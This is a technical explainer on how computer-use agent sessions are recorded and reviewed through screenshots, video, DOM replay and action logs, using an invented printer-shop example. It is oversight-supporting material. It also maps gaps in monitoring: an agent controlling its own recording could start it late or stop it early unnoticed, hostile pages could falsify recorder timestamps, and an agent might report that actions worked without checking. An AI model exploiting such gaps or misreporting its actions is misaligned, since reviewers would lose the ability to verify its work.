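# Screen video and page-structure replay as records of computer-use agent sessions

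## What a record of an agent session contains

A computer-use agent is a program in which an AI model operates a browser or desktop through the interface that people use. It reads the screen, clicks, scrolls and types until it finishes its task or gives up. People who run these agents usually save something from each run so that a person or another model can check the work afterwards. The session record is everything they save from one run. It may include a pixel record, which is screenshots or video of what the screen displayed, and a structured record, which describes the interface as data, for instance as a snapshot of a page's elements or a list of the agent's commands.

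The operator largely determines what the record contains. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for desktop control by Claude models, leaves storage of screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes to the developer's own systems and recommends logging all actions for troubleshooting.

### The observation-action cycle

A run starts when the operator's program sends the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model replies by calling one of them, for example to take a screenshot, click at given coordinates or type a string. The program carries out the call on a real or virtual machine, which may change the interface, and returns the result. The model reads the result and issues the next call. The run ends when the model replies in plain text without calling a tool.

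At each turn, the model receives an observation, which can be a screenshot, a textual tree of the controls on the page, or both. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering six desktop, mobile and web platforms, supports all three modes, but its main experiments use only screenshots because some applications supply an incomplete tree or none. Sessions can be long. People who did the OS-Omni tasks by hand needed 67.54 steps on average.

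Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, write a whole run as a sequence, the trajectory:

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ}

Here o is an observation, a is an action and r is the model's reasoning for choosing it. The browser B produces the next observation from the current observation and action, so oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ). This formula doesn't account for timers, scripts and remote servers, which can all alter a page while the agent is still choosing its next action.

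Agents also no longer take a screenshot after every action. Claude can return several calls in one reply, which Anthropic terms a batch. In one of Anthropic's examples, the batch clicks a search box, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot. The operator's program runs the calls in order and stops at the first failure. It must return an image for the screenshot, but it can return just "OK" for the click and the typing. OpenAI's guide to computer use recommends that GPT-6 Astra write code to operate the interface, and a single script can combine many actions with loops and conditions.

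### One page as elements, image and tree

A web page reaches the browser as markup, which is text with tags in it. The browser converts this markup into a tree of objects, one for each element, attribute and piece of text, according to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*. This tree is the Document Object Model, or DOM. *DOM4* (2015), a W3C web standard, defines it as a "platform-neutral model for events and node trees". Scripts can add, remove and rewrite nodes after the page has loaded, so the DOM may differ a good deal from the markup that the server sent. DOM4 introduced mutation observers, which notify a script of such changes. The open-source page recorder rrweb relies on them.

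The browser also produces the image from the DOM. It matches style rules to the elements, works out each one's size and position, and paints them, some on top of others. An element beneath another is hidden in the image but remains in the DOM.

The browser builds the accessibility tree from the same DOM, for use by screen readers and other assistive software. Each object in the tree can have a name, a description, a role and a state. Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of an on-screen button labelled "Post Comment", which the tree records with the role "button", the accessible name "Post Comment" and the state "focusable". Written out as data, the tree is a nested list. For the page at example.com, Cloudflare's *accessibility tree endpoint* returns a root named "Example Domain" containing a level-one heading and a run of static text.

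The accessibility tree generally leaves out anything assistive software doesn't need, as the New Zealand Government's *Browsers, code and assistive technologies* points out. web.dev's *The Accessibility Tree* compares the result to a 1990s web page, with a few images, lots of links and perhaps a field and a button. Desktop programs can also expose such a tree.

An agent may get less than the full tree. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the web-page counterpart of the desktop tool, the call that reads a page returns only visible elements by default, goes 15 levels deep and should stop at 50,000 characters. Each element in the output has a tag such as "ref_2", which the model can use to click the element without giving coordinates.

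### Commands and network traffic

The action log lists the commands the agent issued, with their arguments and times. It is exact and takes few resources to record, but readers can easily infer more from it than it shows. In OpenAI's interface, the status "completed" means that the model has finished generating a call, which the operator's program has yet to carry out. Shen and colleagues' benchmark uses one "click" command for every platform, and the underlying software converts it to a mouse event on Linux, a tap through a debugging bridge on Android or a test-framework call on an iPhone. If the model writes scripts, the log may contain a loop but not record how many times it ran.

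Some entries are useless without other parts of the record. A click on "ref_3" makes sense only with the page reading that assigned the tag, and the tag can go stale once the page's DOM changes significantly. Click coordinates make sense only with the scale of the image they refer to. Anthropic's sample code shrinks a 1512 by 982 display to about 1330 by 864 before the model receives it, and the model gives coordinates in the pixels of the smaller image. A click that the model places at (600, 400) lands near (682, 455) on the real display. A reviewer who draws the logged coordinates over a full-size video will put the click 82 pixels too far left and 55 too high, which is enough to show it on the wrong button.

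A network log lists the requests a page sent to servers. The version Claude can read gives the method, address, status, content type and timing of each request, one per line. The listed fields do not include the content of the request or the reply. Anthropic leaves the log off by default, and it covers only the time after the automation software attached to the tab.

### A printer purchase (invented example)

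In this invented example, an operator tells an agent to buy a particular printer for at most €200 and have it sent to the pick-up point on Station Street. The agent opens the product page, which has four awkward parts.

| Part of the page | DOM | Image | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A piece of text, "€189" on loading, which a script replaces with "€204" two seconds later | Whichever price stood there at the moment of capture | The same text as the DOM at the moment of reading |
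| Consent banner | An element placed over the lower part of the page; the "Add to basket" button is still there beneath it | The banner, with the button out of sight | The banner's controls and, in this shop, the covered button too |
| Map of pick-up points | One canvas element, a blank area on which a script paints; the pins are not elements | Streets and five pins | One node for the whole map, or none |
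| Payment form | A cross-origin frame, meaning a page from another site (here the payment company's) inside the shop's page, whose scripts cannot read it | The card fields and whatever they display | Often nothing useful for the fields |

Anthropic lists canvas drawings and the contents of cross-origin frames among the things for which the tree often has no useful node, and Claude falls back on screenshots and coordinates for these. To finish, the agent refuses the cookies, puts the printer in the basket, clicks a pin on the map, types a card number and clicks "Place order". The shop shows a thank-you page and records the order in its database.

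### Four things a reviewer may want to know

A reviewer of this purchase might want to know what input the agent received, what the screen showed, what the browser did with the clicks and keystrokes, or what changed in stored data. These four can diverge within a second or two.

Suppose the agent takes a screenshot as soon as the page loads, when the price is €189. It then sends three actions in one batch: refuse the cookies, click "Add to basket", and take a screenshot. The price changes to €204 before the second click, and the panel that opens after that click covers it. A continuous video shows the higher price for about a second, but neither of the two screenshots the agent received includes it. A reviewer with only the video would probably conclude, wrongly, that the agent had ignored the spending limit.

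Claude can also request a zoom, a full-resolution crop of the display, and read small print that a compressed video blurs. Operators may remove old screenshots from a long conversation to save space, so the stored record may include an early image that is absent from the model's later input. Anthropic advises against removing them on its newest models. Each observation in Lù and colleagues' data includes a screenshot, the DOM and an accessibility tree, and a separate function selects what the model receives. One of their four models, Llama 3.3, takes only text. A screenshot in a folder therefore doesn't prove that the agent used it. If the requests that the operator's program sent to the model were saved, they show whether it received the screenshot.

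Images are the natural evidence of what the screen showed, though separate screenshots leave gaps. Page structure is weaker evidence because it can include elements that weren't visible. For example, the covered "Add to basket" button is in the shop's DOM and accessibility tree, but nobody looking at the screen could have seen it.

The browser's response to a click is harder to recover. If the banner still covers the button when the agent clicks, the click goes to the banner. The log entry has the same coordinates either way, and the program may well return "OK". OpenAI's sample code guards against a related error by comparing the click with the position of the permitted control once for approval and again just before clicking, since the page may have moved in between. The agent's commentary is poor evidence of what the click did because, as Anthropic warns, Claude sometimes assumes an action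 worked without checking.

The thank-you page makes it likely that the database contains an order, but the order's price or pick-up point could still be wrong. Shen and colleagues score only the final saved state because a shopping task can look finished while the cart or the budget record is inconsistent. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks agents' work, treats the action log and the agent's closing message as claims, which can direct a search for evidence but can't alone confirm that a requirement is met. A screen showing edited text supports a finding about what is visible, but the checker reads the file to find out whether the text was saved. When the checker could read stored data on Android tasks as well as look at the interface, it reached more decisions with no more false approvals. A file or application-store read supported every additional correct decision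 from the stored data. For WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, the checker had only recordings. On 23% of those runs, the retained observations did not resolve the task, and the system fell back on an initial judgment.

### What one step requires

To judge a step, a reviewer needs to know which control the action was meant for, which control it reached, the value entered, and the state before and after the action. A stored frame may precede or follow its action depending on the dataset, so the reviewer needs to check which state it shows.

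No single source records all of this for the printer purchase. When the agent types the card number, the action log holds the digits but no target, because Claude's "type" command enters text wherever the keyboard focus is. The reviewer has to infer the field from the click before it or see it in an image. A script in the shop's page cannot read the payment frame, so it records neither the field nor the digits. Some agents would instead set the field's value directly, with a command that names both the element and the value, and then there are no keystrokes. For the pin on the map, the log has a pair of coordinates and the DOM has a single canvas, so only the image can connect them to Station Street. For "Place order", the most important state after the step is a row in the shop's database, which enters the session record only if the operator reads it and saves the result.

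## Recording a page's structure and rebuilding it

A reviewer can play back a recording of a page's structure much like a video, although the file holds no pictures of the screen. In this method, called DOM replay, the player builds the page from a stored snapshot of its DOM and then applies the recorded changes in order. Several companies that run browsers for agents do this with rrweb, which website owners also use to study visitors' sessions and reproduce bugs. rrweb's recorder package had reached version 2.1.0 by late June 2026.

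### The first snapshot

The recorder is a script that runs inside the page. If the page is still loading, rrweb by default waits to start recording until the browser's "load" event, which fires once the page's images and stylesheets have arrived. If an agent clicks something before then, the recording contains no click event, and the reviewer sees only the resulting state.

The recorder first writes out the whole DOM as text, numbering every node. rrweb's *Serialization* (2018) gives the example of a page with three tags, html, body and header, whose snapshot has seven nodes. The document is node 1, html is 2, body is 4 and header is 6. Node 3 is a head element that the browser added automatically, and nodes 5 and 7 are whitespace, since text also counts as a node.

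The snapshot deliberately differs from the page's markup in four ways. The recorder replaces scripts with inert placeholders. It saves the current value of a text field, which the markup doesn't contain, as an attribute of the field. It converts relative links to full addresses because the replay will sit at a different address from the original page. It also copies in the rules from external stylesheets, so that styles from a company's internal network still work when someone opens the replay elsewhere.

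### Changes after the snapshot

From then on the recorder saves only what changes. It detects most changes with a mutation observer. According to MDN's *MutationObserver*, a script specifies which part of the page and which kinds of change to watch, and the browser calls a function the script provides when a matching change occurs. rrweb turns the reported changes into events that refer to nodes by number. The recorder and the player each keep a table that matches numbers to nodes and update it as nodes are added and removed, so an event can refer to node 41 without describing its position on the page.

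The recorder writes out new nodes after a slight delay, which can put them in an awkward order. *How does session replay work Part3*, a post by rrweb maintainer yz-yu, describes a script that adds a node called foo and then inserts another, bar, in front of it. When the recorder gets to foo, bar is already on the page but has no number yet, so the recorder enters foo's neighbour as −1. During replay, the player holds foo back until bar has arrived.

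A mutation observer doesn't capture what someone types into a field. The usual remedy, described in BestHub's *Turn Web Interactions into Video*, is to listen for the browser's input and change events and to intercept any script that sets a field's value directly. Scrolling and mouse activity also need their own listeners. An old version of rrweb's code, which Socket reproduces, limits how often it logs a scroll position. According to its release notes, rrweb 2.0 also records text selection and whether a click came from a mouse, a pen or a finger.

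Every event has a timestamp, and the player needs all the events since the last full snapshot. Operators who want to keep only the end of a session can have the recorder take a new full snapshot at intervals. The sample code in rrweb's guide takes one every 200 events and keeps the events from the last two intervals, which comes to between 200 and 400 events.

### Changing a quantity (invented example)

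Suppose the agent from the printer shop opens the basket and changes the quantity from 1 to 2, and a script then updates the total from €204 to €408. In simplified form, with invented node numbers and times, the recording would look like this:

| Time | Event | Node | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Full snapshot | All | Node 41 is the quantity field, with the value "1"; node 46 is the text "€204" |
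| 1,200 ms | Mouse click | 41 | Coordinates of the click |
| 1,450 ms | Input | 41 | New value "2" |
| 1,610 ms | Text mutation | 46 | New text "€408" |

From the page-structure recording, the reviewer can see the field, its value before and after, and the total that the page then displayed, whereas the action log would have only a click at some coordinates and the character "2".

The recording doesn't show that the new quantity caused the new total. The reviewer infers this, safely here, from the 160 milliseconds between them, but a timer or a message from the server could also have changed the price at that moment. The input event also doesn't show how the value was entered. rrweb has an option, off by default, that marks whether an input event came directly from the user. Turning it on would help a reviewer distinguish the agent's typing from a value that the page filled in.

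A price's node number can also change during a session, because many scripts update a price by removing the old text and adding new text. The recorder logs a removal and an addition and gives the added text a new number, so a reviewer who searches the file for node 46 will not find the updated price.

### Replay in a sandboxed frame

The player rebuilds the page inside a frame restricted by the browser's sandbox feature. According to *How does session replay work Part4*, from the same series of posts, the sandbox blocks scripts, form submissions and pop-up windows. It is needed even when the script tags have been replaced, because pages can also carry scripts inside ordinary elements and link addresses, and a script that a filter misses could do irreversible damage. In the printer shop, a missed script might place a second order.

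The player therefore draws an animation to mark the agent's clicks instead of repeating them. The effects of a click appear because the recorder logged them as mutations. The €408 in the example is a stored string. The player can't calculate a total or show what would have happened if the agent had typed 3.

The player times events with a clock that it corrects at each screen refresh, and yz-yu puts the usual delay at no more than one frame. If the reviewer jumps to the fifth minute, the player applies all the earlier events at once and continues at normal speed from there. Many pages change an element's style when the pointer rests on it, but a script can't switch that hover state on, so the player copies the hover rules under another name and attaches them to the element when it replays a mouse event. The replay therefore imitates a menu that opens on hover, usually well.

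The sandbox protects the reviewer too, since an agent may have visited a hostile page. In version 2.0, rrweb's rebuilding function by default accepts only a document created by its own sandbox helpers. To turn off this protection, a developer must set an option whose name begins with "UNSAFE".

### Where replays go wrong

Replay fidelity is how closely a replay matches what the screen showed during recording. *What is rrweb?* (2025), a blog post, promises "perfect visual accuracy". BrowserStack's *DOM recording*, the documentation for a bug-reporting tool that uses rrweb, warns that a recording is unlikely to look exactly like the original page and sometimes shows elements twice. The warning deserves more weight than the blog's promise because BrowserStack is describing flaws in a product it sells. Neither source gives a measured error rate.

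Some errors arise because the DOM never contained what was on the screen. By default, rrweb does not record what a script draws on a canvas. BrowserStack gives Google Maps and the design program Figma as examples. In the printer shop, the replay shows an empty rectangle instead of the map of pick-up points, and the click on Station Street appears somewhere inside it.

An operator can turn on canvas recording. Juice10, a member of rrweb's core team, describes a method for WebGL, the browser's interface for 3D graphics, in which the recorder intercepts each drawing call and the player repeats the calls in order. Version 2.0 can also save images of the canvas at a chosen rate. But *Session Replay Troubleshooting for Browser JavaScript*, from the error-monitoring company Sentry, explains that browsers block the export of a canvas containing images from another site unless that site allows it.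 To show the canvas during replay, the reviewer needs the UNSAFE_replayCanvas option, which lets scripts run in the replay frame. Recording can also alter the page itself. The rrweb 2.0 notes include a fix for a bug that wiped the backgrounds of WebGL canvases during recording, and an agent working from screenshots would have received the damaged image.

Video has the same problem, because the DOM contains the player element and the file's address but no frames. rrweb 2.0 overhauled how it replays pausing, skipping and muting, so a reviewer can see roughly where in a video the agent was if the file is still available. Sentry's replays support only static, publicly hosted video files, not streams. Percy, which saves pages for screenshots, turns the current frame into a still image when a video has no cover picture.

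No rrweb setting makes it record native menus. When someone opens an ordinary drop-down menu, the operating system may draw the options, and BrowserStack lists these menus among the things the recording doesn't capture. The recorder can still log the option the agent chose, because the choice changes a form value, but it can't show the other options the agent had.

Other content is in a DOM that the recorder can't read, such as that of a cross-origin frame. PostHog, whose analytics product includes session replay, says in *Iframe recording* that for this reason it can't record a Stripe payment form or a YouTube player embedded in a customer's site. rrweb has a setting for such frames, but it works only if the recorder also runs inside each frame, and a shop can't install software on its payment company's pages. Shadow DOM, a part of the page that a component such as a date picker keeps in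 its own separate tree, raises a similar problem on a smaller scale. Scripts elsewhere on the page can read the tree if the component's developer declares it open, but normally can't if it is closed.

A third group of errors involves changes that the recorder could have read but the mutation observer doesn't report. Typed text is an obvious example, and recorders differ in how well they capture it. Dynatrace, another monitoring company, warns customers that its recorder misses a new value when a script sets a field's "value" property, because setting the property triggers no event. A recorder that intercepts the property, as BestHub recommends, would catch the new value.

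Styles are a less obvious case, and perhaps a more serious one for a reviewer. A script can build a stylesheet in memory and attach it to the page without adding an element. If that stylesheet hides the consent banner and the recorder misses it, the banner will still cover the "Add to basket" button in the replay. rrweb 2.0 records such stylesheets and later changes to them. It also copies in ordinary stylesheets that load late, and it supports the browser's "top layer", where modal dialogs appear above everything else. Each of these needed its own code, so a recorder is likely to lag behind the newest browser features.

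Pages can also change too fast for the recorder. It writes an event for every change, so a live price feed or a heavy animation produces a very large number of events and may slow the page down. Sentry's recorder stops if the number of changes passes a limit, which the customer can adjust. One of Sentry's examples is a drop-down list with thousands of entries, which is not unusual. A reviewer who doesn't know about the limit could mistake the end of the recording for the end of the agent's activity.

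Even a complete recording may not rebuild properly. By default, rrweb saves the addresses of images rather than the images themselves, which may later change or disappear. If the player can't load a custom font, text takes up a different amount of space and the page scrolls to a slightly different place. Sentry acknowledges that clicks then appear in the wrong location. This can mislead anyone checking an agent, because the replay will show a click on the wrong button when the agent clicked the right one. The recorded event still includes the number of the clicked node, which is more reliable than the position of the animated cursor.

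### Cloudflare's list of limits

Cloudflare rents out browsers that customers' programs control over the network. Its *Session recording*, last updated on 26 September 2026, attributes six limitations to rrweb, but not all of them come from the library. The right-hand column compares them with rrweb's guide and the 2.0 release notes.

| Content | What Cloudflare's recording contains | Inherent, or a matter of settings and version? |
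|---|---|---|
| Canvas | A blank placeholder | Setting: rrweb can record canvases, but doesn't by default |
| Cross-origin frames | Nothing from inside the frame; same-origin frames record normally | Inherent for a script in the outer page alone; solvable if the recorder also runs in the frame |
| Video and audio | The element, without its playback state or content | Partly version: rrweb 2.0 handles playback state, but the DOM still has no frames or sound |
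| WebGL | Nothing | Setting, with some cost to the page's performance |
| Input fields | Masked text | Setting: rrweb by default masks only passwords |
| Pages with frequent changes | A large number of events and a bigger file | Inherent, though the amount depends on the page |

Cloudflare's instructions describe a single setting, "recording: true", and no way to pass rrweb's other options. A Cloudflare customer therefore has no documented way to keep a canvas from appearing blank in the replay. A developer who runs rrweb independently could use those other options to record the map of pick-up points.

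In the quantity example, a reviewer using Cloudflare would see the click on the field and the total rising from €204 to €408, but the masking would hide the "2". The agent's action log would contain it.

Cloudflare's list omits closed shadow trees and native menus, two of the limits that no rrweb setting removes. It also omits stylesheets, possibly because recent versions of rrweb handle most of them, although Cloudflare doesn't state which version it runs.

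### A script in the page or capture by the browser

Website owners have to record from inside the page because the browser belongs to the visitor. An agent's operator usually controls the browser too, and so can also record from outside the page. Debuggers and automation programs use the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) to control Chrome from outside the page. Its command DOMSnapshot.captureSnapshot returns a page's nodes with their screen positions and any styles the caller requests. A program using CDP can also read shadow trees that are closed to the page's scripts. Chrome normally runs a frame from another site in a separate process, so the program must connect to that frame separately. However, the rule that keeps the shop's scripts out of the payment form doesn't apply to the program.

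Each call to this command captures one moment. For a continuous record, the operator would have to call it repeatedly or subscribe to the protocol's DOM change events, and would then need a player that can rebuild a page from them. rrweb comes with a player, so a practical compromise is to use CDP to insert rrweb into every frame, including those from other sites, which meets the condition that PostHog's customers can't. Canvas images and native menus remain outside the DOM with either method.

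A script in the page also shares an environment with the page's own code, which can interfere with it. The rrweb 2.0 notes list protections against old libraries that redefine Date.now, the function scripts use to get the time, and against frameworks that replace other built-in functions. That interference was accidental, but a hostile page could presumably give the recorder false times or remove its listeners on purpose. Capture through CDP is much less exposed to this because the page's scripts can't rewrite the browser's side of the protocol, though they can still fill the DOM with misleading content, which CDP will report unchanged.

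Companies that host browsers for agents don't necessarily use the access they have to record cross-origin frames. Browserless' *Session Replay* explains that the company puts the recorder back into the page after each navigation and joins the results into one replay, but warns that cross-origin frames may be incomplete because of browser security restrictions. Cloudflare omits these frames altogether. Companies may have good reason to hold back, since the frame an operator most wants to see often contains a card number.

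### Agent platforms that use DOM replay

Cloudflare, Browserless and OpenHands all name rrweb in their documentation. Their recorders differ mainly in who turns them on and what they save alongside the page. Browserbase, another browser host, no longer uses rrweb.

On Cloudflare, a program must request a recording when it first opens the browser, and can't add one when it reconnects to a running session. The recording becomes available only after the session closes. It can last from one second to two hours, so a longer agent run will presumably lose its later part. Each tab has its own list of rrweb events and replays separately. If the agent compared printers in two tabs, the reviewer would have to line up the timestamps to see when it visited each page. Cloudflare also saves each tab's network requests, with headers and payloads where available. These can help with the "Place order" step,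 because the shop's reply may give the order's price and pick-up point even if the thank-you page doesn't.

Browserless starts recording when the customer's program connects with the setting "replay=true". It captures console messages and network requests along with the page, and offers ordinary video as a separate product.

OpenHands is a platform for building software agents. In its *Browser Session Recording*, the agent has one tool that starts the recording and another that stops it. The example prompt tells the agent to start recording before it opens any page and to stop at the end. This is convenient for debugging but weak for oversight, because if the agent starts late or stops early, the file won't show that anything is missing. An operator who wants the recording as evidence should start it from a program that the agent doesn't control.

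AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs AgentCore, a browser service for agents. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* says the service captures "Session DOM changes and mutations", along with user actions, console messages, CDP events and network traffic. It doesn't name rrweb or any other library, or say whether the DOM changes come from a script in the page or from CDP. The customer turns recording on when creating the browser, and the service uploads the data to the customer's storage in batches during the session.

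The AWS console plays these sessions in a panel labelled "Video Player", but the stored files are compressed batches of JSON records, which suggests that the panel rebuilds the pages rather than playing video. Sentry puts "video" in quotation marks when describing its replay and explains that the replay reproduces the page's HTML. Before using a replay as evidence of what was on the screen, a reviewer should check whether the stored files contain any images.

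## Recording the screen as images or video

Browserbase recorded its customers' agents with rrweb until January 2026, then replaced it with a system that saves pictures of each page as the browser draws it. The company's detailed public defence of the change is also a general argument for pixel records. The strength of that argument depends partly on where a recorder captures the pixels, because a video of a page and a video of the whole desktop leave out different things.

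### Three places to capture pixels

The operator's program already sends screenshots to the model, so saving them requires no extra capture. These screenshots show what the agent had to work with more directly than any other images. But they can miss what happens during a batch of actions, because the program in OpenAI's *Computer use* takes a screenshot only after the whole batch has finished.

The saved file may also be sharper than the copy the model received. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, the company's servers shrink any image that exceeds 1568 pixels on its long edge or 1.15 megapixels before a Claude 4.6 model receives it. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot exceeds both limits and would arrive at about 1430 by 804. The model may therefore not have been able to read small text, such as a delivery condition, that a reviewer can just make out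 in the saved file.

The browser can also supply a screencast, a stream of images of one page. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, defines an experimental CDP command for this. The caller chooses JPEG or PNG, sets a maximum width and height, and can request only every second or third frame. The recorder has to acknowledge the frames, and Chrome holds back new ones if the acknowledgements fall behind, so a slow recorder gets fewer images.

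Recording at default settings can lose a lot of detail. Playwright, a widely used browser automation library, scales frames to fit within 800 by 800 pixels by default, according to its *Screencast* documentation. A 1920 by 1080 page shrinks to 800 by 450, and letters 14 pixels high shrink to less than 6. The video runs at 25 frames per second by default but contains only as many different frames as the browser produced.

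A screencast shows whatever the browser draws inside the page. In the printer shop, this includes the map of pick-up points and the payment company's card form, both of which an ordinary rrweb recording leaves blank. But a screencast omits the address bar, which is outside the page. If a link took the agent to a convincing copy of the shop on another site, the video would look normal, and the reviewer would need a log of visited addresses to notice the switch. CDP reports these addresses, so the operator can save them with the images.

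A recorder has to capture the whole display to show anything outside the web page. AWS's *Browser OS action* lists print and file dialogs, authentication prompts, right-click menus, system notifications and other windows. AWS added full-desktop screenshots to its agent browser in April 2026, along with mouse and keyboard control at the operating-system level. Each screenshot request returns one PNG, so the operator decides how often to capture the screen.

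| | Screenshots sent to the model | Screencast of each tab | Video of the whole display |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it captures | When the agent or its program asks | When the page repaints, if the recorder keeps up | A set number of times per second |
| Address bar | Only if the screenshot covers the desktop | No | Yes, if the window has one |
| Native dialogs and menus | Only if the screenshot covers the desktop | No | Yes, if the system draws them |
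| Tabs in the background | No | Yes, if the recorder follows them and they keep painting | No |
| Match with the agent's input | The same images, apart from scaling | Approximate | Approximate |

The conditions in the third column occur in practice. Kernel, another company that hosts browsers for agents, switches small browser windows to Chromium's app mode, which has no address bar. Some dialogs never appear on screen. When an automation program intercepts file choosers through CDP, Chrome sends the program an event instead of opening the dialog. The event identifies the frame and usually the upload field, but its listed fields don't include the file that the agent then supplies. A reviewer has to identify the uploaded file from the action log or the network traffic.

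### Browserbase's change of method

Browserbase says that session replay had long been its weakest feature, and that customers tried it, got confused and stopped trusting it. On 15 January 2026, the company announced a replacement that uses a Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) screencast (*Session Recordings*, 2026).

Browserbase's recorder takes an image whenever the page visibly changes, so it takes many during an animation and none if nothing moves for ten seconds. Each image has a timestamp precise to a fraction of a second. Browserbase saves the images as PNG files, which keep every pixel exactly, and sends them to storage immediately. The machine running the browser does no video encoding, because that would take processor time from the customer's agent. Browserbase also considers PNG faster to produce than JPEG, though it gives no timings.

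Other machines encode the video later, in segments. Every ten seconds of session time, the browser sends a message marking the end of a segment. The machines pick up these messages, fetch the images and encode each segment separately. A six-minute session has 36 segments and a six-hour session has 2,160, but with enough machines working at once, both become playable in about the same time. Since customers watch only a small share of recordings, the system can encode just the first 30 seconds or so and leave the rest until someone presses play.

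Because the segments are encoded separately, the encoder labels each one as starting at zero. Browserbase corrects this by overwriting two time fields in each file with the segment's actual start time, measured in clock ticks. This is the segment's number, counting from zero, times ten seconds, times the file's clock ticks per second. At 1,000 ticks per second, the seventh segment starts at 6 × 10 × 1,000 = 60,000 ticks, or one minute.

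Browserbase streams finished segments in HLS, a format in which a playlist lists the short video files for the player to fetch. A playlist can include several versions of a video, normally at different qualities. Browserbase uses a version for each tab, so a reviewer who switches tabs stays at the same moment. Cloudflare's tabs replay independently, and customers have to synchronize them themselves. Browsers often stop painting background tabs to save power. Browserbase says reviewers can watch what happened in these tabs, but doesn't explain how it keeps them painting.

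Browserbase's recorder follows up to ten tabs at once. Browserbase warns that if the agent opens another while ten are recording, the new tab won't appear in the replay. Since May 2026, customers have been able to stream the recordings into their own products through an API, which gives each tab's start and end in milliseconds from the start of the session. In an example from Browserbase's *Introducing the Session Replay API*, the second tab starts at 13,001 milliseconds. To match these times with an action log that uses clock times, a reviewer needs to know exactly when the session started.

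The stored PNG images are lossless, but the reviewer watches them as H.264 video, a format that usually discards fine detail. The documented ways to get a recording are the stream and an MP4 file, and small print may be less legible in either than in the original PNGs.

### Kernel's recorder and its processor limits

Kernel records the display instead of the page. Kernel's *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents* explains that the video program ffmpeg reads from X11, the Linux system that draws windows on the screen, and produces one video of whatever is in front. A "headless" browser runs without a window, so it has no display to film, though it can still produce a screencast.

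A separate program lets customers watch the browser live, and it reads from the same display as the recorder. In Kernel's tests, if either program changed the screen's resolution, the other could crash or produce a corrupted picture. Kernel at first locked the display size during recording. Customers can now force a size change, but Kernel then stops the recording, resizes the window and starts a new recording, so the session is split across recordings. A reviewer should check whether the agent did anything between them.

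Processing power was the harder problem. Kernel's machines had no graphics processors, so the browser, the live view and the video encoder all competed for the main processor. When Kernel tried a 1080p display, the browsers slowed down, the live view became unusable and the recordings lost frames, so Kernel fixed the resolution and capped the frame rate.

Some of this is out of date. The default display is now 1920 by 1080, and Kernel offers browsers with graphics acceleration as a research preview, priced separately. In Kernel's own benchmark, these reach 60 frames per second, six times as fast as its regular browsers, which implies around 10 for the regular ones, presumably on pages with heavy graphics. Recordings can run at 1 to 20 frames per second, according to Kernel's *Start a browser session replay recording*. At 10 frames per second, an error message visible for 80 milliseconds can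 fall between two frames.

The slowdown can affect the agent's behavior as well as picture quality. If recording makes a page load later, the agent may take its screenshot before the price appears and then act differently than it would have without recording. Browserbase reduces this risk by encoding the video elsewhere, but the browser still has to produce the images.

Kernel lets customers start and stop recordings, partly so that they can leave out private steps, and one session can have several recordings. Upstash, a cloud company with a similar service, produces a single video that follows the foreground tab and marks each tab switch. It ends a recording after three minutes without activity on the screen, or after ten minutes regardless of activity. If an agent waited four minutes for a slow server, the recording would therefore end before the response arrived.

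### The argument for recording pixels

Browserbase's case against DOM replay comes down to this:

1. Web pages contain things that DOM replay can't rebuild.
2. When a replay is wrong, it can still look right.
3. What the browser drew on the screen is what happened.
4. So the recorder should save what the browser drew.

Kernel makes a similar, shorter argument, calling DOM methods "lossy" and saying that video shows what the browser "saw". Both companies are describing products they sell, and neither gives a failure rate for rrweb or for its own recorder. Browserbase writes that its old replays "constantly broke", which is good evidence that customers were annoyed, but a failure rate can't be calculated from it.

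DOM replay can't rebuild everything on a page. Cloudflare and Sentry publish lists of what it misses, and they have no reason to exaggerate because both sell DOM replays. But a better setup would have fixed some, though not all, of the failures Browserbase had. Its rrweb interface captured only the primary tab, according to Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)*, whereas Cloudflare uses the same library to record every tab. Browserbase also complains that the recorder couldn't read some nested frames, but a company that controls the browser can put a recorder inside each frame. Browserbase says some sites, including OpenTable's and Salesforce's, may block rrweb. A screencast avoids this because it adds no script to the page.

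There is little doubt that a wrong replay can look right, as when a missed stylesheet leaves the consent banner in place. Browserbase adds that a replay watched days later may show data from the day of viewing, such as in a weather widget or a clock. An image that the player fetches from its original address could well have changed since the recording. The clock is harder to explain, because rrweb disables the page's scripts and Browserbase doesn't say how the clock kept running.

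### Frozen and missing frames

A video can also misrepresent a session while looking correct. The best evidence comes from PostHog, which has no stake in how agents are recorded. PostHog records website visitors with rrweb and wanted AI models to review the sessions, so it played the recordings in headless Chrome at eight times normal speed and captured the playback through a CDP screencast, the mechanism Browserbase uses. PostHog's *Multimodal models need video. We froze time to give it to them* reports that this worked well in early tests, but when several jobs ran on the same hardware, some videos froze for seconds at a time and others skipped parts of the session. The same recording often produced videos of different lengths.

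Two processes competed for the processor, one drawing the page and one capturing it. If the drawing fell behind, ffmpeg repeated the last image and the video froze. If the capture fell behind, images piled up, the system dropped some, and the video skipped. PostHog solved this by having Chrome draw one frame at a time on command and stopping the page's clock between frames. A slow machine then takes longer but makes the same video every time.

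A company that hosts live agents can't copy this solution, because the shop's server won't pause for the recorder and a page with a stopped clock might behave differently. An agent session runs at normal speed, though, so recording it is less demanding than what PostHog does. Browserbase's timestamps should also prevent videos of the wrong length, because the encoder can place each image at the correct time.

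But the timestamps don't show whether the recorder missed any images. Browserbase captures nothing while a page is still, so a still page and a stalled recorder leave the same gap in the file. In the printer shop, a stall could leave €189 on the reviewer's screen for several seconds after the price had gone up to €204. An operator could save an image every second or so even when nothing has changed, so that the reviewer would know from a missing image that the recorder had stalled.

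### Events that the screen doesn't show

The claim that the screen is what happened is the weakest part of the argument, because it holds only for questions about what was visible. As PostHog points out, a model can detect from a list of DOM changes that a button has gained the class "is-disabled", but not that the button has turned grey and slid under the cookie banner, because colour and position exist only once a browser has laid out the page. A screencast captures both directly.

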